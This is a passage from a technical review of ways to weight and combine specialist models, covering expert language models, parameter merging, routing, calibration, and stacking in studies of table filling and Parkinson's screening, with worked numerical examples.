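Learned weights can also keep most of their advantage on unfamiliar data. *VR-JEPA* (2026) combines specialists inside a single network that answers questions about videos. Its learned weights beat equal weights by 2.0 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and by 1.4 points on unfamiliar kinds. But these specialists were parts of one trained system, which may have made their weights easier to learn than those of separate models.

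### How much fine-tuned specialists differ

Later work on fine-tuning supports the idea that a common starting point limits diversity. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) found that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model usually end up with similar solutions. Moving somewhat further from the starting point improved their average, but moving too far lost the benefits of pretraining and made the average worse. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) recommends starting from several different pretrained models when fine-tuning data is scarce.

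Training specialists on different data can still make their errors differ. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (2025) compares ways of varying neural networks that analyse graphs, such as changing their design, settings or training data. Changing the training data made the networks' errors differ most, and combining networks improved accuracy more when their errors differed more.

But disagreement helps a weighting rule only if something indicates which model is right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine general-purpose language models whether one sentence followed from another. The models disagreed fairly often (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55), yet weighting their votes by accuracy raised the share of correct answers only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Their errors were so correlated that the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones.

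Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the possible gain for 15 models on a mixture of exam questions. The best single model answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%, the most that choosing between their answers could achieve. A simple learned router closed about 9% of this gap on held-out questions, too little to distinguish from zero. Two more powerful routers did worse than always using the best model, and a language model asked to choose picked that model every time. Chen concludes that a question contains little information about which model will answer it correctly when the models disagree.

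Weighting models by their own confidence may not help either. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), weights based on each language model's uncertainty, or on its distance from the group's average prediction, did not beat equal weights on unfamiliar text. The study suggests that neither measure could show whether a model that differed from the others was right.

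Learned weights can help more when specialists have clearly separate domains. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 410-million-parameter language model, one each on code, science and fiction. Each copy became much better in its own domain and lost some of its earlier ability in the other two. Averaging their outputs equally gave a loss 1.2% higher than the best single specialist's, while combining them with a trained gate gave a loss 7.7% lower. Unlike the DistilBERT classifiers, these specialists differed enough for the weights to matter.

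Across six such experiments, the gate's advantage grew with divergence, which Kumaresan defines as the specialists' average percentage improvement over the starting model in their own domains:

gain over the best specialist (%) = 0.82 × divergence (%) − 2.72

By this formula, weighting gains nothing when divergence is below about 3.3%. The formula is based on only six experiments, and the fit is loose. For a larger model with 6.9 billion parameters and a divergence of 8.7%, it predicts a gain of 4.4%, but the actual gain was 6.5%. The gate was also trained on the same domains it was tested on, so its success does not show that it could weight the specialists correctly on a new domain.

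## Expert language models: weighting by topic, averaging and routing

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A system can therefore combine the probabilities from several expert models, each trained on one domain, in a linear pool. The system uses the pooled probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the text, and the experts then predict the next token from the longer text. The weights can stay fixed or change with every token.

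Researchers usually score such models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the mean log loss per token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

### An early test in translation

In *Neural Machine Translation Training in a Multi-Domain Scenario*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained separate Arabic–English translation models on TED talks, on United Nations proceedings and on OPUS, a large collection whose language is close to speech. They tested the models on TED talks. The table gives the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

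| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| TED model | 22.1 |
| United Nations model | 20.1 |
| OPUS model | 29.7 |
| Three models, equal weights | 28.9 |
| Three models, weights chosen on development data | 31.5 |
| One model trained on all the data | 33.2 |
| The same model, trained further on TED talks | 35.1 |

Equal weighting gave two thirds of the total weight to models at least seven points worse than the OPUS model, and the combination scored 0.8 points below the OPUS model alone. Searching for better weights raised the score to 1.8 points above it. Fixed weights were enough here because all the test data came from one domain and Sajjad and colleagues could use other TED talks to choose the weights. But training one model on all the data worked better than any combination.

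### Domain weights from Bayes' rule

Fixed weights can fail badly when the topic changes from one text to the next, as they did for the digit networks. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) instead computes the weights from the text itself. It first trains a seed model on mixed data, then copies it once per domain and trains each copy only on its own domain. It adds these copies, each a complete language model, to a collection of experts.

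The weighting method comes from *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021). Let x be the text so far and D the unknown domain it belongs to, one of n. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | x) = Σ p(next | x, D = j) × p(D = j | x)

The first factor is expert j's prediction. The second is the domain posterior, the probability that the text belongs to domain j, and it serves as the expert's weight. By Bayes' rule,

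p(D = j | x) = p(x | D = j) × p(D = j) / Σ p(x | D = k) × p(D = k)

where the sum runs over all domains k. The prior p(D = j) is the domain's probability before any text arrives. The likelihood p(x | D = j) is the probability that expert j gives to the whole text so far, which is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens. This is the distribution-weighted rule again, but the experts themselves supply the densities, so nobody has to estimate them separately. After each token, the system multiplies every expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to that token, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

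Suppose one expert was trained on court opinions and another on medical papers, the two have equal priors, and the text is "The patient sued for negligence". The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word is treated as one token.

| Word | Court expert | Medical expert | Court expert's weight before the word | Pool, domain posterior | Pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
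| patient | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| sued | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.0012 | 0.0023 |
| for | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| negligence | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.052 | 0.031 |

The word "patient" is four times as likely under the medical expert, so the court expert's weight falls to 0.2. The domain posterior then gives "sued" a lower probability than equal weights would. But "sued" is eight times as likely under the court expert, so that expert's weight rises to 0.67, and it reaches 0.99 by the end of the sentence. The domain posterior gives the five-word sentence a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, slightly higher than the 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ from equal weights. The difference would grow with every further word of legal text.

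With equal priors, the product of the pool's token probabilities equals the plain average of the experts' probabilities for the whole text. That average is at least 1/n of the best expert's probability, so the pool's total log loss is at most ln n above the best expert's, however long the text is. For eight experts and 1,024 tokens, the length Li and colleagues used, this is at most about 0.002 per token. Keeping the weights equal at every token can lose up to ln 8, or 2.08, per token if only one expert predicts the domain well.

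The formula assumes that the whole text comes from one domain. The evidence accumulates with every token, so the weights may adjust slowly when the topic changes after a long legal passage.

The prior also matters. Li and colleagues estimate it from 100 sequences of target-domain text and then keep it fixed, so their method needs a sample of the kind of text it will be used on. *HDEE* (2025) extends the method to experts that differ in size or training, and uses equal priors instead.

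Li and colleagues trained eight experts on data such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. They tested the experts on new text from these domains and from eight unfamiliar ones, including computer code and COVID-19 research. The table gives perplexity for models with 1.3 billion parameters per expert. All the systems had the same training budget.

| System | Training domains | Unfamiliar domains |
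|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all domains | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Eight models trained on random parts of the data | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Eight domain experts | 13.0 | 16.3 |

The eight models trained on random parts of the data did worse than a single model, so more models and parameters alone did not help. Li and colleagues suspect that these models' errors were too similar.

### Equal weights for the experts' predictions

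*Branch-Train-Merge* tests equal weights only for averaging the experts' parameters. The results above come from posterior weights, although a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the method as simple averaging of predictions.

The earlier study by Gururangan and colleagues does compare equal and posterior weights for predictions. Its eight experts are parts of one network. Each expert has its own feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and the experts share everything else. The table gives perplexity on the eight unfamiliar domains for two model sizes.

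| Rule | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert for each domain | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal weights | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Domain posterior, equal priors | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Domain posterior, prior updated during the test | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Domain posterior, prior from a sample | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| One ordinary model trained on all domains | 25.3 | 17.1 |

Equal weights beat the best single expert at both sizes but did clearly worse than every version of the domain posterior. At the larger size, their log loss per token was about 0.17 higher than the best version's. That gap is far below the worst case of 2.08, probably because any expert can predict much of ordinary English. The best weighting easily beat the ordinary model at the smaller size but only matched it at the larger one.

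For unfamiliar text, the posterior weights were often spread over several experts. For COVID-19 papers, these were the experts for medicine and two kinds of news. Mixing experts also helped on familiar domains. On Reddit comments, it lowered the larger model's perplexity from 30.6 with the Reddit expert alone to 28.1 with posterior weights, because people on Reddit write about many subjects.

When the experts differ less, equal weights do almost as well as unequal ones. Holtermann, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *What the Weight?!*, trained 21 adapters for GPT-2, each on text from one website. An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a model and trained while the model itself stays unchanged. On ten other websites, averaging all 21 outputs equally gave a mean perplexity of 23.0. Weighting them by the similarity between the websites' sentences gave 22.5. Weights based on the domain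 posterior, fixed for each website, gave 23.1, slightly worse than equal weights. These posterior weights were nearly equal, which suggests that the posterior barely distinguished between the adapters.

*CombLM* (2023) combines only two models, a large general one and a small one trained on the target domain. Simple averaging beat both models on Amazon reviews and legal text, and learned rules did better than averaging. The best rule overall set the weights from the entropy of the two models' predictions and lowered perplexity by 2% to 9% compared with the better of the two models.

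### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

Running every expert for every token takes a lot of compute. Merging the experts, by averaging their parameters once and running the single resulting model, takes less. This is not equivalent to averaging their predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged if a = b = 1 or if a = b = −1. Averaging the outputs of these two networks also gives the input unchanged. But averaging their parameters gives a = b = 0, so the merged network always returns zero.

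Li and colleagues found that merging can fail in this way. The table gives perplexity on the training domains.

| Combination | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all domains | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Parameters averaged, equal weights | 47.4 | 18.0 |
| Parameters averaged, posterior weights | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| Predictions averaged, posterior weights | 17.2 | 13.0 |

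Li and colleagues take the poor results for equal weights as evidence that relevance to the domain matters for averaging predictions as well as parameters. The experiment supports this only for parameters. The study of DEMix layers is better evidence for predictions, and it found a much smaller penalty for equal weights.

How well merging works also depends on how much training the experts share. Without a seed phase, the merged model's perplexity was in the thousands, even though all the experts started from the same random parameters. Averaging their predictions still worked. Holtermann and colleagues' adapters changed only a small part of a shared model, and merging them with equal weights raised perplexity only from 23.0 to 23.4.

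### Weights from clusters of documents

Branch-Train-Merge needs each training document to be labeled by domain, but web text often has no such labels. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) finds the domains automatically. It represents each document by its vocabulary, giving more weight to words that are rare in other documents, then divides the documents into clusters of equal size and trains one expert per cluster.

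To predict the next token, the system measures the distance dⱼ between the text so far and the centre of each cluster. Expert j's weight is proportional to

e^(−dⱼ²/T)

where T controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest clusters. With T = 0.1, the value Gururangan and colleagues used, squared distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 give weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Keeping only the two nearest experts changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

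This method needs no sample of the target domain, and the system can select which experts to run before running any. But the weights depend on similarity of vocabulary, not on how well each expert has predicted the text so far, so an expert that predicts badly keeps its weight as long as the text's vocabulary matches its cluster.

Using only the top two or four experts worked about as well as using all of them, and even the top expert alone beat a single model trained on all the data. With four 1.3-billion-parameter experts active at a time, the system matched the perplexity of a single 6.7-billion-parameter model while using 29% as much training computation. Random clusters did much worse, as random parts of the data had in the earlier study.

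### Ten experts and 256 tasks

*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights, learned fixed weights and input-dependent weights on the same set of experts. The experts were LoRA adapters for Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. LoRA adapters change a model's large matrices by adding to each one the product of two small matrices. The 256 tasks included answering questions, summarising articles and translating.

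An earlier project had trained one adapter per task, grouped the tasks whose adapters had similar parameters, and trained a new adapter on each of the ten groups. Lotfi and colleagues combined these ten experts and measured the log loss on all 256 tasks. The system had no information about which task an input came from.

They compared the combinations with three baselines. The first was a single adapter trained on all the tasks. The second was Arrow, a routing method that selects relevant adapters for new inputs without retraining, according to *Model Merging* (2026). The third was an oracle, which was given the task and always used the expert for that task's group.

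| Method | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of predictions | Equal | Loss of 0.990, better than every baseline except the oracle |
| Average of predictions | Fixed, learned | Better than equal weights |
| Average of predictions | Fixed, chosen for the worst task | Loss of 1.150 |
| Average of parameters | Equal | Worse than the two averages of predictions in the top rows |
| Average of parameters | Fixed, learned | Better than equal parameter weights, but still worse than those two averages |
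| Routing | Input-dependent, learned | Best apart from the oracle |

Equal weights did well partly because each expert had learned a group of tasks instead of just one, which Lotfi and colleagues suggest made the experts' performance vary less between tasks. In support of this, averaging the ten group experts' predictions worked better than averaging those of the 256 single-task experts. Of the single-task experts, 58 were not the best expert for the task they had been trained on.

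The equal-weight loss shows that the experts were useful outside their own groups. If only one of the ten had given the right token any probability, the loss would have been at least ln 10, or 2.30, but it was less than half that. All ten were small modifications of the same model, so they shared most of its knowledge of language.

Learned fixed weights did better than equal weights, probably because there were only ten weights to learn and the training data came from all 256 tasks, which kept estimation error small.

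The weights chosen to minimise the highest loss on any one task, instead of the average loss, did much worse. They also minimised the weighted mean of the experts' own errors, which ignores the benefit of averaging predictions that differ. Only 30% of the experts received any weight.

"Routing" here means computing a set of weights for each input at every layer of the network and using them to average the experts' parameters, rather than choosing one expert. Merging with fixed weights did worse than averaging predictions, but merging with input-dependent weights did better than both. Lotfi and colleagues did not test input-dependent weights for averaging predictions, which might have done better still. The router was also trained on the same 256 tasks it was tested on, so its lead may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

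The trained router was less sensitive than Arrow to the number of experts it could use. Allowing four experts instead of one changed the loss by 0.303 for Arrow but only 0.013 for the trained router.

Lotfi and colleagues also tried averaging the experts' logits, as in a logarithmic pool, but averaging probabilities worked better. They attribute this to calibration, since different experts' logits can be on different scales. Another possible reason is that one expert can veto a token in a logarithmic pool by giving it a probability near zero.

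### Rules that reward agreement

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking for a different problem. The paper combined general-purpose models, or the same model with two different prompts, and measured the probability that an answer drawn from the combination was correct.

Suppose two models agree on the right answer more than on any wrong one. The table shows four ways to combine their probabilities. All except the mean end by rescaling the results to sum to one. The rescaled geometric mean is the logarithmic pool, which Chan and colleagues call the product.

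| Answer | First model | Second model | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Wrong answer A | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The geometric mean and the minimum both favour answers to which neither model gives a low probability. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If both had favoured wrong answer A, the geometric mean would have helped little or not at all.

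Chan and colleagues prove that averaging models' probabilities for complete answers can never give higher expected accuracy than the best model. The average's expected accuracy is the weighted mean of the models' accuracies, here 0.55. Under squared error, by contrast, the average has a lower error than the models' mean error when the models disagree.

These rules should apply to complete answers, but models generate text one token at a time. Combining the probabilities at each token can favour bland openings that are likely under both models, even if they lead to poor answers. Chan and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-2 two prompts, one about a favourite physicist and one about a favourite author. Multiplying probabilities token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", a physicist who was also an author.

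Their solution, sequential Monte Carlo, builds several answers in parallel. At each step, it uses the combined probabilities to add one token to each partial answer, then updates that answer's weight to correct for the difference between the token-by-token rule and the intended rule. When the weights become too uneven, it drops partial answers with low weights and copies those with high weights. With more partial answers, the results approach the intended combination.

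The table shows the expected accuracy, in per cent, of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) when the system combined two prompts using ten partial answers.

| Task | Better prompt alone | Mean | Product | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 35.3 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 38.1 |
| Producing structured data | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 85.1 |
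| School mathematics | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 |

The mean slightly exceeds its theoretical limit in three rows because ten partial answers only approximate the true combination and each test used only 100 examples.

Across three models and five tasks, the minimum beat the mean in all 15 comparisons but beat the better prompt in only nine. On the multiple-choice exam, the minimum did worse than the better prompt for all three models, and on school mathematics Qwen 2.5 fell from 84.8% to 79.1%. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining helps most when both prompts do moderately well on the same examples. There is little to gain if one prompt already succeeds or both fail.

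These findings are consistent with Lotfi and colleagues' result. Two prompts for the same model both address the question, so agreement between the resulting predictions is informative. Among ten specialists, some have little relevant knowledge, and taking the minimum would allow the one with the least to lower the probability of the right token. The two studies also used different measures, log loss on given text and the accuracy of generated answers.

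### The cost of running every expert

Averaging the predictions of ten experts requires running all ten models for every token and keeping them all in memory. Weighting by the domain posterior doesn't avoid this by itself, because each expert has to score the text before the system can compute that expert's weight.

Most of the weight usually goes to a few experts. Li and colleagues extended their collection to 64 experts with a total of 22.4 billion parameters. For tweets about COVID-19, the Twitter and recent news experts had the highest weights, 0.48 and 0.29. Running only the top eight experts gave almost the same perplexity as running all 64. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that generating text with k of K equally large experts takes about k/K of the compute needed to run them all.

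Training the 64 experts also took less processor time, 2,565 hours compared with 6,144 for a single model with 1.3 billion parameters that performed about as well. The experts can train on separate machines that never need to communicate.

Merging with fixed weights takes only one model run per token, whatever the number of experts. Routing as Lotfi and colleagues use it also takes one run, plus computing the weights and mixing the parameters. But the router grows with the number of experts and can have more parameters than the adapters it combines, which is one reason Lotfi and colleagues used ten experts instead of 256.

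A single adapter trained to imitate the learned average of predictions did slightly better than the equal-weight average. It needed only one run per token but required a second round of training.

Sequential Monte Carlo takes longer because it builds several answers at once. On the structured-data task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per example, compared with 1.93 seconds when the system combined two prompts token by token and 4.62 seconds with ten partial answers. Models that divide text into tokens differently have to be combined byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds per example.

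## Table filling and Parkinson's screening: specialists whose scores mean different things

An equal-weight average assumes that 0.8 from one model means the same as 0.8 from another. This was reasonable for the expert language models because they all output the same kind of number, the probability of the next token. Other systems combine scores from quite different calculations, and these scores can also differ in spread. If one model's scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's only from 0.45 to 0.55, the first model largely determines how the average ranks cases, even though the two have equal weight.

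### Three kinds of confidence

*Auto-Fill* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts missing values in spreadsheets and other tables. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the missing value exactly. The system can leave a cell empty, because a wrong value may spread into later calculations.

The system uses three specialists, each a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters:

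- The knowledge specialist gives the value directly, such as the winner of a Super Bowl. Its confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer.
- The reasoning specialist works through the table in words and then states a confidence. Token probabilities are useless here, because once the model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the final answer is almost always close to 1.
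- The coding specialist writes a program that calculates the whole column. Its confidence is the share of the column's visible values that the program reproduces.

The reasoning specialist learned what confidence to state from repeated attempts by a larger model. If the larger model got eight of ten attempts right and stated an average confidence of 95% in those eight, the specialist's target confidence was 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

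A score of 0.8 can therefore mean that the answer's tokens had a typical probability of 0.8, that the model stated 80%, or that a program reproduced four of five visible cells. Even equal scores from one specialist can reflect different amounts of evidence. A program gets 1.0 whether it matches three of three visible cells or 300 of 300.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Liu and colleagues convert each score into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. They ran the specialists on 2,000 held-out cases, recorded each score and whether the answer was right, and fitted a separate isotonic regression for each specialist. Isotonic regression finds the curve with the smallest squared error among those that never fall as the score rises.

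To fit the curve, the method sorts the cases by score and assigns 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it replaces both with their mean, and it continues until nothing is out of order. For example, if five cases have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, only the second and third are out of order, so the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With 2,000 cases, most steps in the curve average many outcomes. The method assumes no particular shape for the curve, which suits three scores with such different distributions.

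For a new cell, the system runs all three specialists and takes the answer with the highest calibrated probability. If that probability is below a threshold the user sets, the system abstains. In one example, a table of flights lacks an arrival time and the threshold is 0.9. The knowledge specialist returns 10:30 with a raw score of 0.418, which calibration lowers to 0.24. The reasoning and coding specialists both return 10:45, with calibrated probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, so the system fills in 10:45. It ignores the agreement between these two specialists, although their agreement is further evidence that they are right.

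### What calibration added

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 2,200 tables from 11 sources, five of which had also supplied training tables. Their main measure was recall at 90% precision, which is the share of all missing cells that a system fills correctly while at least 90% of the values it fills in are right. The table compares isotonic regression against no calibration, Platt scaling (which fits a logistic curve with two parameters) and beta calibration (a more flexible version of Platt scaling). The last column is the expected calibration error, averaged over the three specialists.

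| Calibration | Recall, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.694 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.424 | 0.683 | 0.076 |
| Beta calibration | 0.482 | 0.715 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.503 | 0.733 | 0.028 |

Isotonic regression cannot reorder one specialist's answers, so most of the gain in recall must come from better comparisons between specialists. On familiar sources, the knowledge specialist alone had a recall of 0.428, so adding the other two without calibration barely improved recall.

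The knowledge specialist's scores needed the most correction. Isotonic regression lowered their calibration error from 0.201 to 0.033, while the coding specialist's error fell from 0.035 to 0.029. The raw scores from the knowledge specialist were generally far too low, so a system that compared raw scores probably passed over many of that specialist's correct answers.

The choice of score also affected recall. When Liu and colleagues replaced the knowledge specialist's token probabilities with a stated confidence, recall on familiar sources fell from 0.503 to 0.290.

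Two learned ways of choosing a specialist did much worse. A router that predicted which specialist to use had a recall of 0.158 on familiar sources and 0.423 on new ones. A tree-based classifier that used the three confidence scores reached 0.178 and 0.570. The router's confidence reflects which specialist to choose rather than whether the answer is correct, so it is a poor guide to when to abstain. The differences were smaller when the systems had to fill every cell. Calibrated selection was then right 69.0% of the time, the router 63.4% and the classifier 62.6%.

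Gemini 3 Pro beat them all on that test, with 78.6%. But its mean recall at 90% precision was 0.38, compared with 0.63 for the three small specialists. On six of the 11 sources its recall was zero, because fewer than 90% of even its most confident answers were right.

These recall figures use the best cut-off for each source, chosen using the correct answers. A real user has to set the cut-off in advance and rely on the calibrated probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured calibration over all of each specialist's answers, so the probabilities may still be miscalibrated for the answers the system selects.

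### Twenty-four models of eye movements

Some models' scores are not probabilities. A support vector machine separates two groups with a boundary, and its score shows how far a case lies from the boundary and on which side. *Automated screening of Parkinson's Disease using Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements* (Puerta-Acevedo, Alcala-Durand and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 support vector machines. Participants followed a moving dot with their eyes in 12 tasks, and each model learned from either the horizontal or the vertical eye movements in one task.

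The study included 41 people with early Parkinson's disease and 47 healthy people. The researchers developed the system on 70 of them and kept the other 18 for a final test.

They first used Platt scaling to turn each model's score into a probability. They then compared stacking, a simple mean, and a mean weighted by each model's AUC (or AUROC), which here is the chance that the model scores a random patient above a random healthy person. Because averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle, they passed both means through a second logistic curve.

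Platt scaling limits how much a useless model affects the way a simple mean ranks people. If a model can't distinguish patients from healthy people, its fitted curve is nearly flat, so it gives everyone about the same probability. For example, if a good model gives 0.9 or 0.1 and a useless one always gives 0.5, their average is 0.7 or 0.3, which ranks people just as the good model does. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.6 then restores 0.9 and 0.1. With few participants, however, the useless model's curve won't be quite flat, so the model will add some noise.

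### Weights in proportion to AUC

The weighted mean sets each model's weight to its AUC divided by the sum of all the AUCs. Two models with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70 get weights of 0.53 and 0.47. The weights are so close because a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, not 0, so even a perfect model gets only twice its weight. Subtracting 0.5 from each AUC first would give weights of 0.60 and 0.40.

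In development, the 24 models' mean AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82. With these figures, the formula gives the best model 5.7% of the weight and the worst 2.9%, compared with 4.2% each under equal weights. The seven models with AUCs below 0.5 would still get 23% of the weight together.

AUC also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives two patients scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy people 0.7 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in three of the four patient-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Dividing every score by ten leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but the model now gives both patients a probability of disease below 10%, and its Brier score rises from 0.175 to 0.429. Weights based on AUC would be the same for both versions.

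### Stacking

In stacking, a second model learns how to combine the outputs of the first ones, called base models. Puerta-Acevedo and colleagues used a logistic regression:

p = σ(β₀ + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + β₂₄p₂₄)

Here p₁ to p₂₄ are the base models' probabilities, β₀ to β₂₄ are fitted numbers, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Unlike the weights in a linear pool, the fitted numbers can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

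Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, set out the standard procedure, here with ten groups:

1. Divide the labelled cases into ten groups of about equal size.
2. Set one group aside, train every base model on the other nine, and record the models' probabilities for the group set aside.
3. Repeat this for each group. Every case now has a row with one probability per model and the true outcome.
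4. Fit the second model to these rows.
5. Retrain the base models on all the cases. For a new case, enter their probabilities into the second model.

The second step matters because a model can do far better on its own training cases than on new ones. If a base model has memorised its training participants, its probabilities for them are almost perfect, and a second model fitted to those probabilities would weight it very heavily, even if the base model did no better than guessing on new people. *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection* (2011) gives the same reason for using predictions on held-out cases.

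Ting and Witten stacked three older kinds of classifier on ten datasets. Stacking with a linear regression as the second model beat the best single classifier on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. When the regression received only each classifier's chosen answer instead of its probabilities, stacking did better on five and worse on two. The gains from stacking probabilities were statistically significant on the four largest datasets, which had 3,177 to 20,000 cases. On a dataset where one classifier was far more accurate than the others, the regression gave it most of the weight.

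The Parkinson's study had far fewer cases. It split its 70 participants at random 20 times, with 56 for training and 14 for validation, so the regression had to fit 25 numbers to 56 people. Without a constraint, estimation error would have been severe. The version the researchers selected penalises large weights and can set some to exactly zero. Nine of the 24 models, all based on vertical eye movements, had no influence on the result. The 12 horizontal models accounted for 89% of the total contribution to the output, while AUC weights would have given them about 58% of the weight.

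### A test on 18 people

Stacking performed best in development, but the study doesn't report scores for the two means, so stacking's advantage over equal weights is unknown. Stacking also had more chances to come out ahead, because six of the eight versions of the combination rule the researchers tried were forms of stacking with different penalties.

The selected system had a mean AUC of 0.91 in development and 0.86 in the final test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.00. It correctly classified six of the eight patients and eight of the ten healthy people. All 88 participants came from the same two hospitals, with the same equipment and clinical team, although Puerta-Acevedo and colleagues call this an external test.

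Weights estimated from such small groups are uncertain, as the individual models' results show. One horizontal model's AUC fell from 0.77 in development to 0.48 in the final test, while another's rose from 0.52 to 0.90. In stacking, the first model had accounted for 12% of the total contribution and the second for 2%. Some of these changes in AUC must be chance, since eight patients and ten healthy people give only 80 patient-healthy pairs from which to calculate it.

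### Calibrating before or after combining

When the scores have different scales, each model needs calibration before averaging, but that alone can leave the average badly calibrated. In Rahaman and Thiery's test on CIFAR-100, the individual networks had an expected calibration error of 9.8%, and the average of their predictions had 5.9%. Calibrating each network separately reduced the networks' error to 2.1% but raised the average's to 13.2%. Averaging first and then fitting a single temperature gave 3.4%.

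Those networks all had the same design, so their scores were comparable from the start. The Parkinson's models were not calibrated to begin with, so the study calibrated both before and after averaging. Stacking needs no separate final calibration, because the logistic regression fits the weights and the overall scale together. Calibrating the models first still affects the result, because a penalty on large weights falls more heavily on models whose scores vary little. *Auto-Fill* selects one answer instead of averaging, so it calibrates only before selecting.

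Calibrating before combining requires held-out labelled cases for each specialist, but different specialists can use different cases, and adding a specialist requires only one new calibration curve. The number of fitted parameters grows with the number of models. Platt scaling fits two per model, so 24 models require 48. Calibrating after combining may require fitting only one or two parameters, but every model must score the same labelled cases, and none can have trained on them.

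Fitting one parameter can take very little data. Rahaman and Thiery averaged the predictions of 30 networks trained on about 1,000 images and fitted the temperature on 50 other images. The calibration error fell from 13.9% to an average of 3.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across different sets of 50.

Models can't learn from cases that are held out from all of them. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out only 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best. They also tried giving each network its own held-out set, sharing half with one other network and half with another. Every case was then used to train at least one network, but they could still test pairs of networks on cases new to both. This worked better than a common held-out set in some settings where they held out a lot of data.

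In tests with boosted decision trees, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found that Platt scaling beat isotonic regression when there were fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases. The difference can be small. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a logistic curve with isotonic regression on 50 to 295 cases, and their mean absolute errors, all around 0.45, never differed by more than 0.005. With 50 cases, though, the logistic curve's error varied less from sample to sample. Platt scaling was therefore a sensible choice for the Parkinson's study. *Auto-Fill* had 2,000 cases, about the number at which the two methods performed equally on boosted trees. Isotonic regression did better in *Auto-Fill* because a logistic curve fitted the specialists' scores poorly.

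## Decisions about people: how equal weights can treat groups unequally

Suppose a lender uses three specialist models to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The applicants belong to two groups, one larger than the other. In each group, half of the applicants have a true repayment probability of 0.8 and the other half have 0.2. Specialists A and B can distinguish these two kinds of applicant only in the larger group, and specialist C only in the smaller one. A specialist that can't distinguish them predicts 0.5 for both.

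| Group | True probability | A | B | C | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Larger | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
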